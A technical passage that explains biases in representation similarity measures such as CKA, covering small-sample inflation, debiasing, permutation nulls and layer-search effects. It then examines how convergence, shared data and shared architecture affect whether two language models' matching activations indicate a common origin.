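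The inflation also hides real differences. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that when two Gaussian tables share part of their signal, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared part is. Repeating the calculation above for their tables gives an expected score of about (d + cn) / (d + n), where c is the CKA that an unlimited number of inputs would give. If c is 0.25, then 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions give a score of 0.982, only 0.006 higher than for tables that share nothing.

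The remedy is to leave out the self-comparisons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace the bias mainly to the terms in which an input appears twice, and use a correction that Song and colleagues published in 2012. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The corrected numerator is

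H(K, L) = [ Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ L̃ᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ ] / ( n(n − 3) )

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in K̃ and L̃. The second and third terms do the work of centring without bringing the self-comparisons back in. Debiased CKA is then

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) H(L, L) )

This formula gives 0.001 for Tang and colleagues' random tables. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative for unrelated tables because chance agreement is sometimes below its average.

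### Why real activations show less inflation

The formula d / (d + n) assumes that the activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Chun and colleagues measure the effective number of directions with the participation ratio:

γ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ is 10. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 4,095 others have a variance of 1, γ is about 1,250, although the layer has 4,096 dimensions.

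With unequal variances, the diagonal entries of K are about Σ λᵢ, and the off-diagonal entries have an average square of Σ λᵢ². Putting these values into the calculation replaces d with γ, so the chance score for two such tables becomes γ / (γ + n). With n = 200 prompts and γ = 20, the chance score is 0.09, whatever the nominal width of the layer.

Results from real models fit this. When Tang and colleagues debiased their scores for trained models with no common ancestor, the average fell only from 0.718 to 0.646. If the activations were Gaussian, a drop of that size with 200 prompts would correspond to a γ of about 50, far below the layer widths, which are in the thousands. So small-sample inflation, though a serious problem for random numbers, explains only a small part of the scores in that experiment.

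The inflation can grow again if the variance spreads over more directions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding equal random noise in all directions to a model's activations increased ordinary CKA, as did shuffling that destroyed the correspondence between inputs. The increase from noise cannot reflect shared structure, because the noise added none. Debiased CKA did not rise in either case.

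Debiased CKA gives too low a score when an investigator records only some of a layer's dimensions. If both representations have the same γ and the investigator records Q dimensions of each, Chun and colleagues estimate that the score is about 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q) times its true value. With a γ of 300 and 200 recorded dimensions, two perfectly matching representations would score about 0.40. This mainly affects neuroscientists, who can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain. An open-weight model gives access to every dimension, but the same problem would arise if the investigator kept only a random sample of columns to save memory.

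According to Gröger and colleagues, the chance level of Procrustes rises with width, much like that of CKA. The average CCA score for unrelated tables is highest when the width is close to the number of inputs, and PWCCA approaches its maximum once the width exceeds that number. SVCCA changes little with width because it keeps only the main directions. RSA avoids the problem because it leaves out self-comparisons and uses a correlation, which averages 0 when the pairing is random.

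### Choosing the best of many layers

Investigators usually do not know which layer of A corresponds to which layer of B, so they often compare every layer of A with every layer of B and report the highest score. If A has 32 layers and B has 24, that makes 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be above the average chance score.

Gröger and colleagues give an upper limit for this effect. Suppose that the chance scores for all M pairs of layers have the same mean μ, and that σ is a measure of their spread such that the probability of exceeding the mean by t is at most exp(−t² / 2σ²). Then

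expected maximum ≤ μ + 3σ √(log M)

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof does not require the scores to be independent, which is important because neighbouring layers have similar activations. It adds up the probabilities that each pair exceeds a given value, and this sum cannot be less than the probability that at least one pair does.

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. It is 2.58 for 768 pairs, and doubling the depth of both models raises it only to 2.83. The formula gives an upper limit, which for 768 pairs is 7.7σ above the mean. If the scores were independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum would be a little over 3σ above the mean. If σ is 0.01, the layer search adds about 0.03 in the independent case and at most 0.08. The search could therefore make a negligible similarity look slight, but with a σ this small it could not turn a score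 of 0 into 0.7. Both σ and the effect of the search are larger when there are few prompts.

Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect with simulated models whose layers contained only random numbers and had eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The maximum CKA was consistently higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting the score for each pair of layers separately did not solve the problem, because the correction also has to account for picking the highest of many scores.

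### Probe sets that any model would sort alike

Suppose that A and B separate animals, arithmetic and code, but arrange the prompts within each topic in completely unrelated ways. Suppose also that the topic accounts for only 10% of the variance in each model's activations, and that the other 90% is noise of equal size in 1,000 directions. If the three topics are equally common and equally far apart, their differences lie in two directions, with 5% of the variance in each. With unlimited prompts, CKA would be

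(2 × 0.05²) / (2 × 0.05² + 1,000 × 0.0009²) = 0.0050 / 0.0058 = 0.86

Debiasing would not reduce this score, because it does not come from having too few prompts. The similarity is real but limited to a distinction that the investigator built into the probe set. A mutual nearest-neighbour score would be less misleading, but topic would still inflate it. If each prompt's ten nearest neighbours in each model are all on its own topic and otherwise random, the expected overlap for topics of 80, 60 and 60 prompts is 0.15, three times the usual chance level of 0.05.

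Inputs that look alike can also produce a high similarity score without any learning. Cui and colleagues show this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with ResNet-18, an image classifier. They scrambled a trained network twice, adding different random noise to every weight each time, then compared the first layers of the two scrambled networks on 20 small pictures. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar pictures. Pictures with similar pixels produce similar activations in an early layer almost regardless of the weights. The small sample may also have inflated the 0.99.

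Their correction starts from a third table, K⁰, which contains the similarities between the raw inputs. It subtracts from each network's table the part that K⁰ predicts:

corrected K = K − αK⁰

where α is the regression coefficient that makes the remainder as small as possible. CKA on the remainders was 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the original and its fine-tuned version, which is the order one would expect.

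The correction works mainly in early layers. In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether 50 networks trained on the small pictures were more similar to a network trained on ImageNet than scrambled networks were to one another. In the fourth of eight layer blocks, corrected CKA identified all 50 trained networks, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28% of them, depending on the scrambling method. From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than a few percent. Later layers probably respond more to what a picture shows, which pixel similarity does not capture. An investigator could subtract the effect of shared words in prompts in the same way, but this would miss the similarity between two prompts about spiders that have no words in common.

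Symmetries in the probe set can also have the opposite effect and make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. Units in these networks responded to particular ranges of angles, and the position of those ranges differed from one network to another. The position had no clear effect on how well a network reproduced the pictures, but CKA between two networks fell as the difference in position grew (a correlation of −0.91). A low score on a probe set with this kind of symmetry is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently.

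### The permutation null

The permutation null is a general way to find the chance level for a particular pair of models, score and probe set. It keeps both tables of activations but destroys the pairing between their rows:

1. Choose the score, the layers and the number of shuffles, K.
2. Compute the score for the correctly paired tables. Call it s.
3. Put the rows of B's table in random order and leave A's as they are. A's activation for a prompt about spiders may now be paired with B's activation for a piece of Python code.
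4. Compute the score again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K shuffled scores.
6. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as s.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s) / (K + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the correct pairing as one of the possible pairings, so p can never be 0. Gröger and colleagues use 200 shuffles, so their smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. If the correct pairing is no different from a random one, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Their simulations, with 128 to 4,096 inputs, agreed with this.

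The shuffled scores can also be used to rescale s. Let τ be the value that marks off the top 5% of the scores, counting s among them. Gröger and colleagues define the calibrated score as

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

In the earlier example, tables with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.982. If τ is 0.9765, the calibrated score is about 0.24, close to the true value. Calibration makes models of different widths easier to compare. In the same researchers' reanalysis of convergence, it removed the apparent rise of CKA with model size.

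An investigator who searched across layers for the best match has to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, applying the same new order to all of B's layers, comparing every pair of layers and keeping the highest score. The p-value then comes from comparing the best real match with the best matches found by chance.

For mutual nearest neighbours, the average score between unrelated models is k/(n − 1). A prompt's k neighbours in B are then a random selection from the other n − 1 prompts, so each of its k neighbours in A has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore k²/(n − 1), which the score divides by k. With 200 prompts and k = 10, the average chance score is about 0.05. If the prompts' overlaps were independent of one another, chance scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.005, so even a very weak similarity of 0.07 would be well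 above chance and have a very small p-value.

Shuffling can show that a high score means little. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. With recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was the same whether or not the pictures were in the right order. With brain scans, the right order gave only a slightly higher score. Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correctly ordered scans. Without shuffling, a researcher could have taken the high ordinary scores as evidence that the networks process pictures like a brain.

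The test assumes that the prompts are interchangeable if the models are unrelated. That assumption fails if the probe set contains groups of related prompts, such as ten rewordings of each of 20 questions. Gröger and colleagues then recommend shuffles that preserve the groups, for example by reordering prompts only within each group.

The same idea helps with obvious topics. In the example where A and B agree only on the topics, debiased CKA is about 0.86 with the correct pairing and close to 0 after a full shuffle, so the models easily pass the ordinary test. If the investigator instead shuffles prompts only within their own topic (animals, arithmetic or code), the score stays at about 0.86 because the topics still line up. The p-value would then usually be unremarkable, as it should be, because the models share no detail within topics. But the investigator can only do this for groups they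 know about. If the prompts also differ in length or punctuation, agreement on those features may still look like similarity.

Passing the permutation test shows that the match is not due to chance, but it doesn't identify the cause. A fine-tuned copy of A would pass, and so would a model trained separately on the same text, or one trained on different text that had also learned to distinguish spiders from Python. Two networks with random weights might also pass if their activations preserve enough of the similarity between the inputs. All of these could have the same p-value of 0.005, because each would be compared only with shuffled versions of itself.

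## Why do separately trained models come to group inputs alike?

Two unrelated models can pass a permutation test because they have converged, meaning that both have learned the same real distinctions between inputs. As convergence increases, an investigator can conclude less about the models' origins from a match between A and B.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the idea that networks trained with different objectives and data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph of a spider and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same spider, and models trained on enough images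 or enough text would come to represent the same world.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models converge on similar representations. First, fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Second, if a best representation exists, large models are more likely to find it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations. Third, a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and there are fewer of those.

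They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealized world, which consists of separate events, each matching exactly one picture and one sentence. The proof concerns contrastive models, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, such a model gives observations a and b vectors f(a) and f(b) for which

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

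P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and the logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. If a and b each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000, they occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 4.6. Since every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences. A picture model and a text model would therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA would be 1.

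Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof does not apply directly to real models. They offer colour as an example where a similar result still appears. Arranging colours by how often they occur together in pictures gives roughly the same layout that language models learn from text, and both layouts resemble how people perceive colours.

The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from two comparisons. The first covered 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more about which pictures were near neighbours. The second compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Each picture and its caption counted as one input. The better a language model was at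 predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

The highest score in that comparison was only 0.16, which means the models shared, on average, fewer than two neighbours out of ten. The agreement is still real, because chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

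### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using the permutation null to correct for width and for the search across layers. They compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with five families of vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. For each score, they then measured how closely it followed the language models' ability, as a correlation across pairs:

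| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Much or all of the rise in global similarity as models improve disappears, while the rise in neighbour overlap remains. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so some similarity remains. A comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern.

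Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are near each other. They add that the distances between nearby inputs do not match across models. To test the claim about distances, they used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two inputs is exp(−distance² / 2σ²), so that only very close inputs count when σ is small. At σ = 0.1, the score was close to 1 before calibration and close to 0 afterwards, and for most pairs of models the calibrated score was no higher than chance.

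The finding about distances is less secure than the one about neighbours, because σ = 0.1 may be too narrow to test anything. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.80 between Wikipedia pictures and their nearest neighbours in the vision model DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared distance of 0.40, which the formula converts to a similarity of about two billionths at σ = 0.1. If Gröger and colleagues also scaled activations to length 1, each input had almost no similarity to any other input in either model, which left almost nothing to compare. At σ = 0.5 the same neighbour would have a similarity of 0.45, and at that setting they found agreement above chance.

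Shi and colleagues dispute the loss of the CKA trend, arguing that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. This can happen because the chance level of that maximum rises with the effective number of dimensions. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, a drop they could predict from the activations of single models. When they used fixed layers, at middle depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

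Shi and colleagues also examine a claim by You and colleagues (2026) that models share a larger structure, the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. Every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the picture and text models that Shi and colleagues tested, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score.

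### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%. In a collection this small, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models may share a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 inputs but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For example, in a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

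When k, the number of neighbours compared, stayed at 1% of the collection, the overlap was stable. So picture and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is really this coarse agreement. Comparing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test, as Shi and colleagues also point out, so the fall to 0.008 does not mean that the earlier overlap was spurious.

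Models trained on the same kind of data agree in much finer detail. Same-modality pairs, such as DINOv2 and the vision part of CLIP, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues also gave language models long descriptions of ImageNet photographs and compared how the models arranged descriptions within a single class. Six language models had RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another, even across families. The maximum is 1, so a fine-tuned copy could score only slightly higher than an unrelated model on such a probe set.

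Model capability matters too. If better models agree more, an investigator who uses weak models as the unrelated references will overestimate how suspicious a match between two strong models is. The investigator also can't safely extrapolate from older models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models against DINOv2 and found that the newer ones did not follow the earlier trend when the researchers measured ability by reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

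For A and B, the ten nearest neighbours among 200 prompts are the closest 5%, which is an even coarser scale. Any two capable language models would probably agree well beyond chance at that scale, so such agreement is weak evidence of a common origin.

### Features and transfer between language models

Convergence might also extend to the individual concepts that models represent. Lan and colleagues suggest that even where two models' sparse autoencoders learn different features, those features may be arranged similarly once rotation is ignored. They report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and within groups of features for a single theme, such as emotions. They compared the themed groups' scores with those for shuffled pairings of the same features and for random groups of the same size, and both comparisons make chance an unlikely explanation. But the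 models in each main pair share a developer, so the results cannot separate convergence from shared data, a shared training recipe or inherited weights.

They also cite an example from different model families. Features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Any large collection of English text reflects the order of the calendar, in which January follows December. Separately trained models could each learn the circle from such text, so finding it in two models is little evidence that one came from the other.

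A more demanding test is whether something learned from one model's activations works on another's. A researcher working alone tried this informally on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. On 10,000 passages of general text, the highest debiased CKA for each pair of models from different families was between 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.91 for the two Llama models. All the scores between families were above chance in a permutation test.

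The researcher then fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on general text and used it to transfer simple classifiers. Between the two Llama models, a classifier that picked out sports news was 97% accurate after the transfer. From Gemma to Qwen, it was 71% accurate, and a classifier for positive and negative film reviews did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment was small and tested transfer between only one pair of model families, but it suggests that the structure Gemma and Qwen shared was too coarse for most practical uses.

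The CKA scores of about 0.2 are far below the 0.61 to 0.80 that Tang and colleagues found with the same debiased score for models with no common ancestor. They are even further below the RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on picture descriptions. The three experiments used different models, prompts and layers, and RSA is a different score from CKA. No single threshold could separate related from unrelated models in all three experiments. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that an activation depends on both the model and the input, so properties of the models alone are unlikely to explain how similar their activations are.

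Convergence found on one dataset may also fail to appear on another. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested a claim that training image classifiers to resist small, deliberately misleading changes in pictures makes them more alike. On ImageNet, the more resistant models did have more similar activations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, only one of four similarity scores showed a significant trend. The models' predictions for ordinary pictures agreed less as resistance increased, so even where activations converged, this did not make the models behave alike.

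### A shared world or a shared web

Separately trained models may group inputs alike partly because they share training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that complete independence is unattainable for today's large models. It calls models independently trained if they differ in architecture, objective, training procedure and selection of data, even when some of the data comes from the same sources. Two models that meet this definition might group inputs about spiders alike because they learned from different descriptions of the same animals, or because they learned from the same web pages.

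*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity of trained language models to shared architecture and shared statistics of the data, and rejects the idea that they are converging on a common model of reality. Its main evidence is that models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). This suggests that much of a high score can arise without learning, but it does not show why the trained models were similar. The score for random weights could also come partly from similarities between the inputs, as in the scrambled image classifiers described earlier.

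*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers more specific evidence that text statistics matter. Three of the four models it tested reliably clustered concepts related by topic, but only Mistral reliably clustered synonyms whose wording hid the connection. Related concepts often occur in the same passages, so a model can learn to group them from word patterns alone. The paper also found that a model's architectural family predicted alignment better than its developer or data source. The paper leaves the cause open because architecture and training data tend to vary together.

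Another proposal is that models converge on language. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues from 58 models that models trained on other kinds of data move towards language models. Symmetric scores such as CKA cannot detect this direction because they are the same whichever model comes first. If the proposal is right, agreement between models may reflect how people describe the world as much as the world itself.

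A model that follows the formula from the idealized proof converges on the probabilities in its training data, which helps explain why the causes are so hard to separate. Two models trained on the same web pages would approach the same table of similarities, but so would two models trained on different pages drawn from the same web. To distinguish shared documents from convergence, researchers need observations where the two would produce different results.

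One way to test the role of shared documents is to compare a language model with a vision model trained only on pictures. The vision model was not trained on the language model's text, so shared documents cannot easily explain why the two agree on broad categories. CLIP is less suitable for this test because it was trained on pictures with captions, and Huh and colleagues found that it agreed with language models more than other vision models did. The comparison cannot show how much of the finer agreement between two language models comes from shared documents, because two language models would receive the same kind of information even with no documents in common, while a vision model would not.

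Researchers can also change the training data and keep everything else the same. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) does this with models of 300 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, to find out why language models represent numbers alike. In one version, the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, which destroyed any information about which numbers occur together. The vectors for numbers still had almost the same periodic pattern, though other aspects of their geometry did depend on the information that such changes removed. Two models could therefore share the periodic pattern because numbers have similar frequencies in both their training sets, even if the sets have no documents in common.

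A more direct experiment would split a large text collection into two halves with no documents in common. Researchers could train several models on each half, using the same architecture but new random starting weights each time, and then test whether pairs trained on the same half are more similar than pairs trained on different halves. Any extra similarity would come from the shared documents. If there were none, sharing documents would have had no measurable effect.

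An investigator working with finished models could look for agreement that facts about the world would not explain. Suppose that a widely copied web page lists an invented name as a species of spider. If A and B both group prompts containing that name with prompts about spiders, and models known not to have seen the page do not, shared data would explain the agreement better than convergence on the facts would. B could also have acquired the error by starting from A's weights or learning from A's answers.

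## How much of a match comes from shared architecture?

A and B may also match because their developers built them in similar ways. People often use "architecture" loosely to cover several things, and two models can share any of them without the rest. One is the layer design, the calculation that each layer performs. Most language models are Transformers, which use a step called attention to let each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, while a few, such as Mamba, use other designs. Two more are width, the length of each activation vector, and depth, the number of layers. The tokenizer and the rest of the training recipe are not strictly architecture, but developers tend to reuse them along with a design. The last is the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

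### Seven models with and without training

Tang and colleagues tested how closely models match when they share only their design. They compared seven Transformers with no common ancestor: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. They gave each model 200 randomly chosen questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded the last token's activation at each layer for every question. They then computed debiased CKA for each pair of models. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69.

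They then kept the seven designs, replaced all the weights with new random numbers and repeated the comparison with the same questions. The scores for most pairs fell to between 0.31 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46, and a few stayed relatively high. Since only the weights had changed, this is good evidence that training made these models more alike and that architecture alone does not explain the 0.69.

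The untrained networks probably agree because similar inputs produce similar activations, as with the scrambled image classifiers. In an untrained Transformer, the last token's activation is a mixture of random vectors from the tokens in the prompt. Two questions that share many words therefore get similar mixtures in every model, even though each model has its own random numbers. If so, the 0.46 reflects the wording of the questions as well as the design of the models.

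The untrained networks' score of 0.46 doesn't show that architecture accounts for two thirds of the trained models' 0.69, because the trained models may agree about different things. Suppose the untrained networks agree only on which questions share words, and the trained ones only on which questions share a subject. Then none of the 0.69 would come from the agreement present before training. An investigator could check this with the correction that Cui and colleagues used for pictures, by subtracting from each trained model's table of similarities the part that its untrained version predicts.

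All seven models in the experiment are Transformers, so it also does not show whether a Transformer and a Mamba model with random weights would match any less.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had the highest score, 0.798. They share a developer, an architecture and probably much of their training data, so the score cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored only slightly lower, at 0.774.

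### When training makes models less alike

Other experiments show directly that the two parts cannot simply be added together. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small models with the same architecture (GPT-2 small), tokenizer and recipe. Five models learned from simple English stories, five from Python code, five from C functions, five from the same functions translated into assembly code, and five from those functions in machine code. Within each group, the models differed mainly in their random seed.

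Parra gave all the models the same English sentences and averaged the CKA over the last eight of the twelve layers. Models from the same group scored 0.69 to 0.90, depending on their training data, and untrained networks scored 0.67. Models from different groups scored as low as 0.50 for Python and C, and 0.23 for Python and machine code. The models in these pairs match in every aspect of architecture, but training on different data left them less similar than two untrained networks.

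The 0.67 is the less certain figure, because it comes from only two untrained networks and Parra does not mention debiasing. A rough correction for small-sample inflation would lower it to between 0.5 and 0.6, still far above 0.23. The code models were also tested on English, which most of them had rarely encountered in training, and their activations might match more closely on code.

The scores within groups show how much the seed alone can matter. Two models with the same design, tokenizer, recipe and data may score only 0.69. That is no higher than Tang and colleagues' average for models from mostly different developers, though the two studies used different versions of CKA. A high score between seeds doesn't always mean much. The machine-code models scored 0.86 with one another, but their activations varied in only about three effective dimensions, which left little room for them to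 differ.

An even larger reversal appears in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, which compares Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base, a model with a different design. In the middle layers, CKA was almost 0 for the trained models and above 0.8 for untrained versions. Neighbour overlap gave the opposite result:

| Models compared | Score | Trained | Random weights |
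|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language models with no common ancestor | Debiased CKA | 0.69 on average | 0.46 on average |
| GPT-2 small, same data, different seeds | CKA | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small, Python and machine code | CKA | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base | CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

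Neither CKA figure for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 is reliable. The probe set had only 48 inputs (24 pairs of words or phrases), and with so few, two tables of random numbers as wide as these models' activations would score about 0.94. The score for the untrained models could be mostly an artefact of the small probe set. The paper attributes the low score for the trained models to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate CKA but affect neighbour overlap less. Parra's experiment is better evidence that training can push a match below the floor.

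The floor can also be close to 0. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained encoders, networks that turn pictures into activations, matched 30 to 100 times better than their untrained counterparts. CKA cannot exceed 1, so an untrained score 30 times lower would be at most about 0.03. There is no standard figure for what architecture contributes, so an investigator has to measure the floor for the particular models, prompts and score. This takes little compute because it requires no training.

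### The Llama design with other training data

A second approach is to compare models that have the same design but different training data, such as Llama-2-7B and the separately trained OpenLLaMA and Amber. In the 2024 paper on REEF, Zhang and colleagues compared every layer of OpenLLaMA and Amber with every layer of Llama-2-7B and reported low similarities. They also reported low similarities between Llama-2-7B and its successor, Llama-3-8B, and between InternLM-7B and InternLM2-7B.

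Another result in the same paper suggests that "low" may be relative. Zhang and colleagues also tested FuseLLM-7B, which combines Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B but has almost the same weights as Llama-2-7B. Its CKA was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B. Because CKA is a cosine, two models with a CKA very close to 1 must have almost the same CKA with any third model. If all three comparisons used the same prompts and layer, the CKA between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA must be between 0.65 and 0.69.

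The paper counts the 0.67 as a success because it treats OpenLLaMA as one of FuseLLM's parents. But Llama-2-7B would score about the same with OpenLLaMA, even though neither model derives from the other. The two tests may have used different versions of OpenLLaMA, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The scores are also ordinary CKA computed on only 200 prompts, so they are somewhat inflated by the small sample.

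Both results show that sharing the Llama design is not enough to bring two models' scores close to those of fine-tuned copies, which were above 0.99 in the same paper. The design may add little to the score, since MPT-7B, which lacks it, scored only 0.05 lower than OpenLLaMA. But this is a single comparison, and the two models also differ in their training data.

### Family, age and size in 43 language models

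*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of which properties of language models best predict how similar they are. It compares 43 models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion weights. Seven of the families are Transformers. The other three are Mamba and Mamba-2, which are state-space models that carry a running state, and RWKV-7, which is a recurrent network, an older type of design that also processes text one token at a time.

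They did not use CKA. Each model received about 7,700 artificial sentences, such as "The woman who sees the girl likes the queen", which differ in 12 known features, including whether the subject is singular and what kind of relative clause the sentence contains. The calculation then had four steps:

1. For each layer, measure the distances between the activations of the sentences.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the order of those distances from differences in the 12 features.
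3. Shuffle one feature at a time and record how much worse the prediction becomes. The list of losses is the layer's linguistic signature.
4. Compare how the signatures of two models change from the first layer to the last, allowing for different numbers of layers.

Of the model properties tested, release date best predicted the differences in signatures, followed by family. The number of weights, the amount of training text and the depth contributed less. Architecture class (Transformer, state-space or recurrent) and the ratio of depth to width contributed little. In one example, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B was close to a layer of Mamba-790M and far from one of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is a Transformer like Pythia and much closer to it in size.

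Layer design may still matter despite this result. Jalouzot and colleagues used release date partly as a proxy for details that tend to change together from one generation of models to the next, such as the type of attention and the way a model keeps track of word order. Release date also reflects changes in training data and computing power that are hard to find out. Family is just as broad a measure, since models in a family usually share a design, a tokenizer, a training recipe and data. The match between Pythia and Mamba may also come from shared data, since both were trained on the Pile.

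Jalouzot and colleagues left out width and vocabulary size because both were too closely correlated with family and number of weights to be tested separately. A linguistic signature also covers only the chosen features of one kind of sentence, so two models could have similar signatures but a low CKA.

The finding about architecture class has some independent support. *NinaXander* (2026) cites a comparison of Transformers and Mamba by Wang and colleagues, who found that most sparse-autoencoder features were similar in the two designs. They also found similar circuits for predicting the next token from a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

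### Layer design or training objective?

Research on vision models gives more weight to architecture. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) calls architectural family the main predictor of similarity between these models. On both CKA and Procrustes, Transformers formed a tight group, while convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, formed a looser one. The Transformers included models trained on labeled, unlabeled and captioned pictures, so their grouping did not depend on a single training objective.

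Training objective can affect similarity more than architecture does. Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, compared 12 vision encoders that learned to classify pictures, to recognize altered versions of the same picture or to match pictures with text. Their average CKA, calibrated with a permutation null, was 0.865, although they included both Transformers and convolutional networks. The figure was only 0.116 for two encoders that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The gap depended on the probe set, with a ratio between the two figures of 7.4 on ordinary photographs but only 1.2 in a comparison across other kinds of picture.

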